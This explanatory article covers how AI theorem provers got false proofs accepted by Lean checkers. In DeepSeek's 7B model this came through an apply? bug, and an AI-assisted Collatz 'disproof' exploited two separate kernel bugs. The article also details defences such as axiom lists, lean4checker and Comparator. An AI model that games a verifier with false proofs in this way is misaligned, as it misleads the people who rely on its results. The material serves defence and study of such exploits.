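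*LeanTree* (2025) presents a proof-search tool that takes a simpler precaution, banning `apply?` unless the user asks for it. The ban blocks this one loophole with little downside, since a finished proof hardly ever needs the tactic, but it doesn't protect against loopholes that nobody has found yet.

### What the false proofs did to the scores

The first version of DeepSeek's paper presented the trick as an achievement. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the 7B model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model hadn't, which brought the total to 62. They noticed that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, and suggested that this helped it with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

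Their own results contain a warning sign. The 7B model did this in the mode where it writes a proof directly, without reasoning in words first. In that mode it did worse than the 671B model on the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark (attempts per problem) | 7B model | 671B model |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test set (1,024) | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| ProofNet test set (1,024) | 24.7% | 31.2% |
| ProverBench (512) | 49.5% | 52.3% |
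| PutnamBench (1,024) | 23 problems | 16 problems |

Reasoning first improved the 7B model's scores on the other three benchmarks but lowered its PutnamBench score from 23 to 11. Without reasoning first, it had beaten a model nearly a hundred times its size, but only on PutnamBench. Given both results, the 7B model may have passed some problems there without proving them.

DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to users in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says the 671B model's outputs show no sign of this.

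The main results held up when rechecked. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked all 49 of the large model's proofs with SafeVerify, a stricter tool written by a Lean user, and all of them passed. Two of the problems had faulty formal statements that made them too easy. With those corrected, the score was 47 out of 657, still a record by a wide margin. Another user ran SafeVerify on the miniF2F proofs. One ran out of memory at first but passed on a larger machine, and only the proof with `apply?` failed. That proof belonged to the validation set, so the score of 88.9 percent on the test set didn't change.

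It is less clear which model wrote the false miniF2F proof. The revised paper credits the 671B model with one fewer validation problem than the original did, so a user in the thread concluded that the 671B model wrote the proof. But the original paper suggests that the proof came from the training curriculum, in which a general-purpose model split each problem into steps and a 7B prover filled them in. The curriculum accounted for 220 of the 222 validation problems listed as solved. The 671B model added only two, both in a different category from the false proof.

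If the false proof came from the curriculum, the server accepted it during training, and later versions of the model may then have been trained to imitate it.

### An audit of every accepted proof

The 7B model is still available, and other researchers use it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested it in August 2026 along with two other provers of about the same size, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a Kimina prover. The paper compared making a fixed number of independent attempts with using the same number in a tree search. In the tree search, the model also proposes intermediate goals in ordinary language and rates them, and goals that lead to accepted proofs get more of the remaining attempts.

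They then audited every proof that the server had accepted on all four of their benchmarks. They added a command to each file that lists the theorem's axioms, and recompiled it. If the list included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind Lean's placeholders, they removed the proof from the score. If the proof also contained `apply?` or the functions on cardinal numbers, they deleted the suspicious part and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled. `apply?` alone didn't count against a proof.

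All the proofs they removed came from DeepSeek's 7B model on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the server | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 added one real proof and four false ones. The checker accepted all five, so the accepted total overstates the benefit of the extra computation.

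The figures don't clearly show that the tree search favors the loophole, even though it uses the server's verdict to decide where to look next. At 128 attempts, the audit removed about 43 percent of the accepted proofs from the tree search and 44 percent of those from independent attempts. The search found more of both the proofs the audit removed and the proofs it kept. At 32 attempts the shares were 41 and 31 percent, but the second figure is only four proofs out of 13. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search either, and they ran PutnamBench only once per setting.

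They used Lean 4.15.0, in which users had not been able to reproduce the silent failure. Here the theorems did exist, and they depended on the placeholder's axiom. The false proofs passed because the first round of checking relied on compilation and a text search for the word `sorry`, which doesn't appear when a tactic inserts the placeholder. The Kimina Lean Server, which Vamshi and Yang also used, had flagged one of DeepSeek's published proofs as incomplete in May 2025, so catching such proofs evidently depends as much on how a test program reads the server's reply as on which server it uses.

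The audit is limited because it relies on the same Lean installation that accepted the proofs and looks only for placeholders. Vamshi and Yang say that they are not Lean experts and that their screening for suspicious patterns can find only the known trick. Checking the list of axioms is a broader test, since it would reveal a placeholder from any source, but it doesn't show whether the theorem matches the one in the benchmark.

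### Altered theorems and invented axioms

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) set out to close that last gap. LongCat-Flash-Prover is a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. The team trained it with a server that sorts proofs into passes, failures and proofs with placeholders. Some files can pass without proving the theorem the model was given. The team's examples include files that change the theorem's statement or conditions, add axioms the model made up, or set up a special context in which Lean compiles the theorem.

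DeepSeek's false proofs never reached the kernel, but these files do. The kernel correctly accepts them because the altered theorem has a correct proof and the desired result does follow from the invented axiom. Even a verified checker would accept both.

To block these files, the team wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured form of the text. A second program checks that the tree of the submitted proof matches the tree of the original statement. The team adds a proof to the training examples only if it passes both Lean and this comparison. It applies the same test to proof sketches, which still contain placeholders, and uses similar checks during reinforcement learning, so the model gets no reward for proving the wrong theorem. With the checks in place, LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 41.5 percent of PutnamBench with at most 220 attempts per problem.

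Comparing syntax trees can miss a change in what a statement means, because the meaning of Lean text depends on the definitions before it. In Jiang's thread, David Xu gave an example of a file that redefines the square root notation, after which Lean accepts a proof that the square root of 2 is 2. The text of the statement stays the same. SafeVerify rejected the file because it compares statements after Lean has translated them into its core language, where the difference is visible. A checker that compares syntax has to detect and reject the added definition instead.

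Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit of five Lean benchmarks mostly concerns faulty problem statements, but it also lists further loopholes. One is `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on running compiled code. People have used compiler bugs to prove False with it. Another is an axiom already in the problem file or its imports, which a prover can cite to finish the proof without cheating. A third is powerful automation. The tactic `decide` legitimately proves some statements by brute computation, but if a benchmark states a problem too concretely, the tactic may solve it without the reasoning the problem was supposed to test.

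They recommend using a repaired version of Lean, inspecting each theorem's axioms and applying the strictest available check when computing rewards in training. They also warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. That is a sensible assumption when designing tests, but the evidence doesn't establish that provers will always do this. Vamshi and Yang found no hidden placeholders in accepted proofs by the two other provers, and Xin saw no `apply?` in the output of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, although it was also trained with a check based on warning messages.

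### Did the model learn to cheat?

People in Jiang's thread disagreed about this. Zhu first thought that the universe mismatch was a coincidence. After tracing the bug, he found it hard to explain why the 7B model would bring in `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", and concluded that it had discovered and exploited the flaw. Rute asked why, in that case, the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, since it could have "solved" every problem that way. Aniva replied that DeepSeek probably hadn't trained it for long enough.

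"Learned to cheat" can mean that training made an accepted pattern more common, or that the model distinguishes real proofs from fake ones and writes fakes because they pass. There is good evidence for the first meaning. The pattern combines two unusual ingredients, both of which the bug needs, and it appears in a large share of the 7B model's accepted PutnamBench proofs. The process could start by accident, when the model tries `apply?` on a step it can't prove, a function on cardinal numbers happens to be nearby, and the server returns a 1. The weights in GRPO also suggest an answer to Rute's question. The model can usually find a real proof on miniF2F, so the trick adds little reward there, but on problems as hard as PutnamBench's, the trick may be the only way it earns any.

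But reinforcement learning may not have been the main cause, despite the heading in DeepSeek's paper. The trick shows up in the direct mode, which writes no reasoning, while Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning mainly as a way to improve the mode with reasoning. The direct mode learned largely by imitating proofs that the server had accepted. If some of those were false, the model could have learned the trick by copying them. Both kinds of training use the same faulty check to decide what the model learns from.

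DeepSeek could settle this part of the question by giving the same problems to its saved copies of the model from successive stages of training and counting how often the pattern appears. A better test would be to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the faulty server and the other with a repaired server. If the pattern spreads only in the copy trained with the faulty server, the faulty reward caused it. If it spreads in both, it has some other source, such as human-written files in which people left `apply?` in unfinished work.

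Nobody has produced good evidence for the second meaning. In direct mode, the model writes no reasoning that we could check for signs of intent. In the discussion of Rute's list, the user GasStationManager gave a more modest interpretation, that the proofs are correct by the model's standard because the server has always accepted them.

Experiments could also test this. Researchers could tell the model in its instructions that the checker now rejects placeholders from `apply?`. The model should then drop the trick if it was trying to get its proofs accepted, but keep using it if it was merely acting from habit. Researchers could also show the model pairs of real and fake proofs and ask which are valid. If it recognises the fakes but still writes them for problems it can't solve, it would be fair to call this cheating. Failing to recognise them would suggest habit, although a small model trained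 only to write proofs may be poor at answering such questions anyway.

The results on physics problems in Vamshi and Yang's audit fit a habit somewhat better than a general strategy for fooling the server. On one set of 200 problems, the 7B model produced the suspicious pattern for only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Since the model failed on most of the set, we would expect it to have used such a strategy more often. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it had learned too little formalised physics to set up the context the trick needs, which would also explain the result.

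A false proof harms its recipient just as much whether the prover wrote it out of habit or to get it accepted, but the difference helps predict what happens after a loophole is closed. A prover acting out of habit repeats the same patterns, so a search for known patterns will find most cases, and closing the loophole makes them fail. A model that aims at acceptance, or one that is still in training, can go on to exploit another weakness. When Aniva proposed a setting that would forbid new axioms in the rest of a file, Carneiro replied that it would work until the tool learned to switch the setting off.

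GasStationManager advised laboratories to build the safest possible proof checking into training from the start. This slows training, because each iteration produces thousands of candidate proofs and a safer check of each one takes more computation. Otherwise, laboratories discover the loophole after the model has learned to use it, and repairing the server then doesn't undo what the model learned.

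## How Lean checks an untrusted proof, from check marks to Comparator

In the Lean Language Reference, the chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the developers' instructions for checking a proof from an untrusted source. It starts by distinguishing honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof comes from someone who is trying to write a valid one. The proof, its tactics and its other metaprograms can contain mistakes, but they have no code that serves only to get around the system, such as a setting that makes Lean skip the kernel. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or take over the computer. The developers count every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

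That word is harsh for the output of a model that may have no intentions, but it only determines which precautions the recipient should take. DeepSeek's 7B model, for example, got false proofs accepted, and there is no good evidence that it did so intentionally.

The chapter describes four checks of increasing strictness: the check marks in the editor, the list of axioms a proof uses, a replay of the stored proof with a tool called lean4checker, and a judging program called Comparator.

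| Problem with the proof | First check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A placeholder in the theorem's own proof | Check marks |
| A bug in an honestly written tactic | Check marks |
| A placeholder in an earlier theorem that the proof uses | Axiom list |
| An invented axiom | Axiom list |
| Reliance on compiled code, which may give a wrong answer | Axiom list |
| A theorem that a metaprogram added without the kernel | lean4checker |
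| A stored file with a corrupt structure | Comparator |
| Notation that changes what the statement means | Comparator |
| Code that attacks the computer during the build | Comparator |

The developers recommend Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and they put all unreviewed AI output in that category. They later write that it should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. (An older version of the Lean Language Reference mentioned only the marketplaces and competitions.) The two recommendations are hard to reconcile. For AI-written proofs, it is safer to use Comparator every time.

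### What the check marks cover

In the editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They don't appear if the proof has a gap or an explicit `sorry`, or while Lean is still checking it in the background. An unintentional bug in a tactic can't produce them either. The developers consider the marks sufficient for everyday work.

On the command line, a build that finishes without errors or warnings should give the same assurance. This depends on Lean reporting every problem, and it did not report the hidden placeholders in DeepSeek's proofs.

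The check marks cover only the theorem beside them. When the kernel checks that theorem's proof, it takes the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports as given, so the theorem still gets its check marks if the proof cites a lemma whose own proof is just `sorry`.

### Reading the list of axioms

The command `#print axioms` closes this gap because its list includes the axioms behind that lemma. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Even simple theorems can need them. For example, the theorem that "P or False" equals P uses `propext` because it equates two propositions.

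Any other entry needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means that the theorem or a result it uses is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code. Anything else is an axiom that someone added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. According to the Lean Language Reference, a project can make its build fail whenever a theorem's list of axioms changes, so that an update to a library it uses can't introduce an axiom unnoticed.

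A script that reads the list should allow certain axioms by name and reject all others. Searching for suspicious axioms is riskier, because the list has sometimes been incomplete. Until a fix in September 2025, recorded in the Lean Language Reference's release notes, the list left out axioms that were mentioned only in other axioms. The list for a proof that used compiled code could therefore omit `Lean.trustCompiler`, whose only purpose was to reveal such proofs.

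### Why compiled code enlarges the trusted base

Lean can prove some statements by calculation, such as that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The `decide` tactic finds a procedure that determines whether the statement is true, and Lean evaluates the procedure by unfolding its definition step by step. The kernel can check this, but it is slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code and runs it. If the procedure returns true, the tactic adds that result as an axiom, and the rest of the proof relies on the axiom without the kernel repeating the calculation.

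The proof then depends on the machine code being correct. We have to trust Lean's compiler and the fast, hand-written substitutes that the libraries attach to some functions. These substitutes may not match the definitions that the kernel uses.

A single disagreement is enough to prove False. Suppose a function f returns d on the input x according to its definition, but the substitute returns c, and c ≠ d. The kernel can prove f(x) = d by unfolding the definition. Running the compiled code gives an axiom from which f(x) = c follows. Together these give c = d, a contradiction. The prover chooses x, so the disagreement matters even if no sensible program would ever use that input.

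In *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, the Lean user cmlsharp (2025) reported such a disagreement in a function that combines the elements of an array one by one. If the caller gave a stopping position beyond the end of the array, the definition stopped at the end, but the compiled version skipped every element and returned the starting value, so the sum of 1, 2 and 3 could be either 6 or 0.

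Lean used to record such calculations with a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, under which a true-or-false expression a equals b if the compiled code for a returns b. To check a proof, the kernel ran the compiled code. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, showed that a proof could exploit the kernel's running of compiled code without using the axiom. He gave the kernel a program that reads random data, so it could return true on one run and false on the next. When the kernel happened to get both answers, it accepted a proof of a contradiction with an empty axiom list. Carneiro suggested making the function that runs compiled code an axiom, so that it would always appear in the list. Lean later tracked these calls with `Lean.trustCompiler`.

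In *Heads up*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) announced a clearer arrangement in which the tactic, rather than the kernel, runs the code, and each calculation gets its own axiom. The axiom's name shows which theorem and tactic it came from, and a reader can look up what it states. Lean adopted this in version 4.29.0 and removed the old machinery in version 4.35.0. A second checker still can't confirm the calculation, because it has the axiom but not Lean's compiler.

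### The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits based its bogus September 2026 proof of the theorem on the substring function `String.Pos.Raw.extract`. According to the Lean Language Reference, a string is a sequence of characters in Lean's logic, but a running program stores it as an array of bytes. The function's definition and its compiled version therefore work on different representations of a string.

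The definition and the compiled version disagreed about a one-byte piece of a string at an astronomically large position. There is nothing at that position, so the definition gives the empty string. The compiled version returned the whole original string, which contained the words "a truly marvelous proof", a reference to Fermat's margin note. The researchers proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`. Together, the two results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the researchers derived the theorem from this contradiction.

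Lean 4.33.1 displayed blue check marks beside it. The marks were correct in the sense that the kernel had checked a valid derivation from the axioms in the file, but one of those axioms was false. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A recipient who followed the developers' instructions would have noticed the fourth axiom and known that the proof relied on compiled code.

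But the extra entry doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a legitimate proof that uses `native_decide` has one too. The developers regard compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside legitimate tactics such as `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers. That is reasonable when the tactic determines what the computer calculates, but a hostile prover can choose the calculation, so it can search the library for a function whose two versions disagree. The simplest protection is to refuse all such axioms from an untrusted prover, even though this also rejects some legitimate proofs.

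The compiled function could also use memory that Lean had already freed. Lean's developers merged a fix for that about three hours after Trail of Bits reported the problem, and the fix for the disagreement followed within five days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) page lists both fixes. The problem affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, so checking the axioms is even more important on a server that still runs an old version, as DeepSeek's did.

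### Replaying stored proofs

A theorem can also have a clean axiom list without having a proof. A metaprogram can use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel. Even if the theorem is `False`, `#print axioms` may report that it depends on no axioms.

lean4checker catches this. When Lean builds a project, it stores the declarations and proof terms in binary files whose names end in .olean. lean4checker reads these files and replays the declarations through the kernel, which rejects a theorem without a valid proof. This also catches some accidental errors in Lean's own bookkeeping, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel. To save time, the user can tell the tool to assume that certain libraries are correct. The developers recommend running it automatically as part of a project's routine tests, partly to deter simple attacks.

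The tool doesn't replace the axiom list. The kernel accepts any well-formed axiom, so a replay of the bogus Fermat proof should succeed.

lean4checker also assumes that the stored files have the right structure. An .olean file resembles a snapshot of Lean's memory and is full of pointers, which are numbers that give the location of other data. To load it, Lean maps the file directly into memory and follows the pointers without checking them. This is harmless if Lean wrote the file. But an attacker can create a file whose pointers lead outside it, or one that contains a number or string in a form Lean would never produce. The checker may then crash, misread the proof or get contradictory answers from routines that expect well-formed data. The remedy is to transfer the proof in a plain format and validate each part of it while reading.

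The build that produces these files is dangerous too, because a metaprogram can change the file that states the theorem. The developers warn that once a malicious library has compromised the system, no further check is meaningful. Opening the proof in an editor to look for check marks carries the same risk, because Lean has to run the code to produce them. The instructions for an earlier, stand-alone version of Comparator, on the *Comparator* page of Reservoir, the Lean package repository, therefore require that the recipient has never tried to compile the proof. Someone who suspects a proof should start with Comparator instead of working through the four checks in order.

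### Comparator step by step

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built Comparator to support the AIMO mathematics competitions for AI systems. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called it at best a beta version but encouraged people to use it for AI-written proofs. Comparator now comes with Lean as a command in Lake, Lean's build tool.

1. On a trusted machine, the recipient writes a challenge file that states the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A configuration file names the theorems and lists the permitted axioms.
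2. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs. The proofs can use other results that the file imports.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the computer. Any metaprograms in the solution run here.
4. An exporter, also in the sandbox, reads the .olean files and writes the declarations and proof terms to a plain text file with one record per line.
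5. Outside the sandbox, Comparator parses the text and validates its format. It never loads the solution's .olean files into its own memory.
6. Comparator compares the theorems in the challenge and the solution. The statements must match exactly, and so must every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
7. It traces the axioms behind each proof and rejects the solution if any of them is not on the permitted list.
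8. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, and through any additional checkers that the recipient has chosen. All of them must accept it.

By the fifth step, the prover's code has finished running and only data remains. Like SafeVerify, Comparator compares statements in Lean's core language, so it catches a solution that redefines the square root sign. It also compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, such as the definition of addition, so a solution can't replace them.

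The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* chapter describes the sandbox, a Linux program called bubblewrap. Code inside it can read the system's tools and libraries but not change them. It can't access the user's home directory, which might contain passwords or keys, and it can write only to the project's build directory. It has network access only while Lake downloads the libraries the project needs. Comparator can run without the sandbox on other operating systems, but the result is then trustworthy only if an expert isolates the program in some other way.

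The recipient can also build the proof on a separate virtual machine, or have a third party build it, and give Comparator only the exported text. This helps with very large proofs. To check a whole project rather than a particular theorem, the recipient can run a simpler command, `lake check`, which uses the same sandbox, replays everything and rejects any nonstandard axioms. It has no challenge file, so it can't check whether the project proves what someone asked for.

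The Lean team's benchmark for AI provers, *lean-eval*, shows how to divide the files. According to its Reservoir page, solvers write their proofs in separate files and don't change the statement, the configuration or the short connecting file that directs Comparator to the solver's theorem.

### Adding more checkers

At the time of the developers' older instructions, Comparator used only the official kernel. The stand-alone version then added nanoda as an optional second checker, so that a false proof had to pass both. The current version has a `--paranoid` option that adds nanoda, Lean4Lean and three other checkers, and the developers advise using it for every potentially malicious proof.

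Two of the added checkers, con-leche and con-ron, are verified. con-leche comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore can't accept a proof of False if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as its correctness proof assumes. con-leche thus protects against programming errors and, unlike nanoda, also against an unknown contradiction in Lean's logic.

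The drawback is that some valid proofs fail. Lean's Kernel Arena includes valid test proofs that Lean4Lean rejects and others that con-leche declines to check. Comparator requires every chosen checker to accept, so under `--paranoid` one such refusal makes a correct solution fail. The recipient then has to find out which checker refused and why, which is more work than reading a single verdict but much better than ignoring the refusal.

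### What the recipient still has to trust

According to the newest version of the developers' instructions, a positive result from Comparator depends on these assumptions:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator's own code, which connects the steps, is correct.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the chosen checkers at once.
- The challenge file contains no mistakes or misleading notation.
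- The recipient has met the requirements for running Comparator.

Comparator's requirements are easy to overlook. The recipient must start without a build directory from an earlier attempt, must not run Comparator from an administrator's account, and must trust the project's configuration and every library it requires. The solution must also not exploit unknown flaws in any other software or hardware on the machine.

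The stand-alone version of Comparator used a different sandbox program, landrun, which had a vulnerability. Users had to guard against it by starting Comparator with an extra restriction until a fix planned for Linux 7.1.

According to Comparator's instructions on Reservoir, the kernel can safely run in the same process as Comparator, because at that stage a hostile proof can at worst make the kernel wrongly accept it. The reference-count bug of summer 2026 makes this argument less convincing, because a proof that corrupts memory might interfere with other parts of the same program, such as the code that reports the verdict. Comparator now runs the additional checkers separately, which is a useful precaution.

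People still have to examine the challenge file. Lean's elaborator translates both the challenge and the solution, so if it mistranslates the statement the same way both times, the two versions will still match. The Ethereum Foundation explains in its account of a Lean verification project that a bug in the elaborator can't prove False but could make the kernel verify a valid proof of the wrong statement. Some independent checkers can print a statement without the notation defined in the source file, which makes such errors easier to find.

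When a challenge asks the prover for a definition, Comparator can check that the definition has the right type, but a person or another program has to decide whether it answers the question. A challenge might ask for a number larger than 37 and a proof that it is larger, and 38 would be a fair answer. Another might ask whether a conjecture is true or false, and require a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to the answer. A prover can then give the conjecture itself as the answer. The proof is trivial, uses no suspicious axioms and passes every checker, but it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true.

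The assumption about bugs in the checkers is harder to assess. According to release notes in the Lean Language Reference, exporting the proof blocks attacks on kernel bugs that only a metaprogram running in the same process can exploit, but other kernel bugs survive the export and reach Comparator. Adding checkers helps with these, but one proof can still pass checkers that share no bug by exploiting a different bug in each. Ramana Kumar demonstrated this in July 2026 with a flaw in the official kernel that could get past Comparator and, according to the Lean Language Reference, an unrelated flaw in nanoda.

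## The Collatz "disproof" that passed two checkers

In March 2026, four months before Kumar's demonstration, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argued in his essay *Who Watches the Provers?* that such an attack should be hard. He wrote that Lean has several independent checkers, that an attacker would have to defeat them all, and that at least one of them had caught each kernel bug so far. For example, nanoda caught a 2022 bug in the official kernel's arithmetic.

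This argument holds even if every checker has bugs, as long as the bugs differ and the recipient of a proof runs more than one checker. In early 2026 many recipients didn't. The Lean team's public Comparator website, for example, began to run nanoda by default only after the events of July.

In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls the kernel's soundness "essential for AI safety" and warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut.

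The Lean Kernel Arena lets anyone compare the checkers. According to Lean's timeline, it went live in April 2026. It runs each checker on the same collection of exported proofs, some valid and some deliberately invalid, and shows which ones the checker gets wrong. In June the collection had 102 valid proofs and 49 invalid ones. It has since grown to 150 valid and 97 invalid, and the additions include tests for the bug Kumar used.

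A checker can reject every invalid proof in the collection and still be unsound, because the collection contains only tricks that somebody has already thought of. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that rejected all 49 invalid proofs in June. A few weeks later, a soundness bug in nanoda itself became known. Crashes also improve nanoda's score. *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site can't tell whether nanoda rejected a proof or failed in some other way, so it reports both as rejections.

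### From 25 to 28 July

The Collatz conjecture is that we always reach 1 if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. From 6, for example, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Elsenhans, who wrote a program to test the conjecture on numbers with a billion digits, says that others have confirmed it for every starting number up to 2^71, or about 2.4 sextillion. A disproof would have to show that some starting number never leads to 1.

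On 25 July 2026 Kumar published a Lean repository that seemed to contain a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it had no placeholders. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long. Anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see the cheat, and so could the language model Claude. In the forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas, who both work with formal proof, bet on whether a more convincing fake will appear. Max explains that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped create.

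On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576 on Lean's bug tracker. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the team pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected. It rates the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", because an attacker could corrupt Lean's results but couldn't steal data or shut anything down. That scale suits ordinary software better than a proof checker, which people use only to get correct results.

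### The argument that the official kernel skipped

Lean's kernel translates each nested inductive type into a group of plain types that refer to one another, rather than having separate rules for nested types. A comment in the kernel's source code, which a user quotes in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, the public record of the Lean community's chat, describes the translation. If a tree's nodes each hold a list of trees, the kernel makes a private copy of the list type that can hold only trees, and treats the tree and the copy as two plain types defined together. It checks them, works out the induction rule, and then replaces the copy with the ordinary list type. The finished rule has one part for trees and another for lists of trees.

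The copy can leave something out. For example, a type called Box might have two parameters, the type of its content and a label. A box stores content, but none of its fields uses the label. Programmers call such a label a phantom parameter and use it to avoid confusing, say, a length in metres with one in feet.

Now suppose that each node of the tree holds a labelled box of trees. In the kernel's private copy of Box, the content type appears in a field, where the kernel checks it. The label doesn't appear in any field, so it is missing from the copy. The kernel checked only the copy, so nothing checked the label. An attacker could use a label that broke the typing rules, which was enough to get a proof of False accepted.

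An unused label can do so much damage because much of the kernel's later work assumes that every expression it handles has already passed a type check. For example, Sonanoda's main shortcut is to skip comparing the types of proofs when it compares two expressions that contain them. This is valid only if both expressions are already known to be well typed.

The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments. A second change makes it check that they behave as parameters, which must stay the same throughout a type's definition.

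Ordinary Lean source text can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator also checks the label and reports an error. A metaprogram can trigger it by passing the declaration directly to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprograms misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or change its memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad declaration however it arrives. Comparator didn't protect against the bug, because the bad declaration remains after export.

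### The unrelated bug in nanoda

Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, so to pass both checkers, Kumar's proof needed an argument there that nanoda would wrongly accept.

Nanoda's bug was in how it checked projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first number out of a pair. Lean's core language records it as the name of a structure type, the position of the field and the value that contains the field. A checker must confirm that the value belongs to the named type. The old nanoda didn't check the name, so it could accept a projection that named one type but was applied to a value of another. Jeremy Chen reported this, and a fix was in place about a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in the official kernel.

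On de Moura's account, the two programs would have responded like this to three kinds of bad proof:

| Error in the proof | Official kernel before the fix | Old nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary type error in the skipped argument | Accepts | Rejects |
| A projection with the wrong type name, elsewhere in the proof | Rejects | Accepts |
| A projection with the wrong type name, in the skipped argument | Accepts | Accepts |

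Kumar's proof was of the third kind. The two bugs happened to fit together. The official kernel missed any error in one particular place, and nanoda missed one particular kind of error, so an error of that kind in that place got past both. If each program had instead missed a different kind of error, an invalid proof that passed one would normally have failed the other. An attacker therefore needs a bug in every checker, and a single proof must be able to exploit them all.

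De Moura's account is more credible than VulnCheck's, which attributes both faults to the official kernel, because his team repaired the kernel and the Lean Language Reference also describes the two bugs as unrelated. If VulnCheck were right, the wrong type name alone would have been enough to get the false proof past both programs, and the case would be much worse for de Moura's argument.

### Why both bugs turned up in the same month

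The official kernel's bug affected every earlier version of Lean 4, yet it was discovered within about a week of a complementary bug in nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that both bugs were found then because models strong enough to find them had become available.

The coincidence is less surprising if people find such bugs often. Suppose they find one a year in each program, at random times. The chance that a bug in one is found within a week of some bug in the other is then about 4 percent. If they find one a month in each, the chance is about 37 percent. Breitner's explanation is therefore compatible with Kumar's, because stronger models make such coincidences much more common.

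Stérin's experiment with Rocq, four months earlier, is independent evidence that models can find such bugs, but it doesn't show whether Kumar's model found the nanoda bug unaided. Chen's report is probably too recent to have been in the model's training data, but the model could have found it online or read the fix in nanoda's source code. Records of the model's work might settle this, particularly if they show that it found the bug before Chen reported it.

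The report can explain at most half of the exploit, because nobody had publicly reported the bug in the official kernel. Kumar and his model had to find that bug themselves.

If the model used the report, a published fix helps attackers target people who still use an older version, and the remedy is to update quickly. If it found both bugs by itself, the same method can also work against an up-to-date installation, because the model may find the next pair of bugs before anyone else does.

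### Whether independent checking still works

De Moura concludes that it does, because Kumar needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He adds that users need current versions of both. His March claim also holds in a narrow sense, because a corrected nanoda already existed when Kumar published his repository.

This is less reassuring for someone who had to decide that week whether to believe a proof. A recipient who had last updated nanoda in early July would have seen two checkers accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean4Lean shared the July bug with the official kernel, and nanoda shared a different bug that the developers fixed in August. A recipient who added only one of these checkers would still have been exposed to one of the bugs.

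The Lean team now follows nanoda's changes daily so that Comparator and its benchmark for AI provers stay current. This gives attackers less time to exploit a known bug. But a malicious change to nanoda would also reach users sooner, so the team has to protect nanoda's source code as carefully as the kernel's.

By November the case had become a standard reason to doubt AI-written proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes two reactions to OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Some people say the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others reply that a check in Lean is weak evidence, because Lean had a soundness bug and may have more, and because AI systems exploit loopholes. Buzzard thinks both reactions go too far.

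### How long a better fake would last

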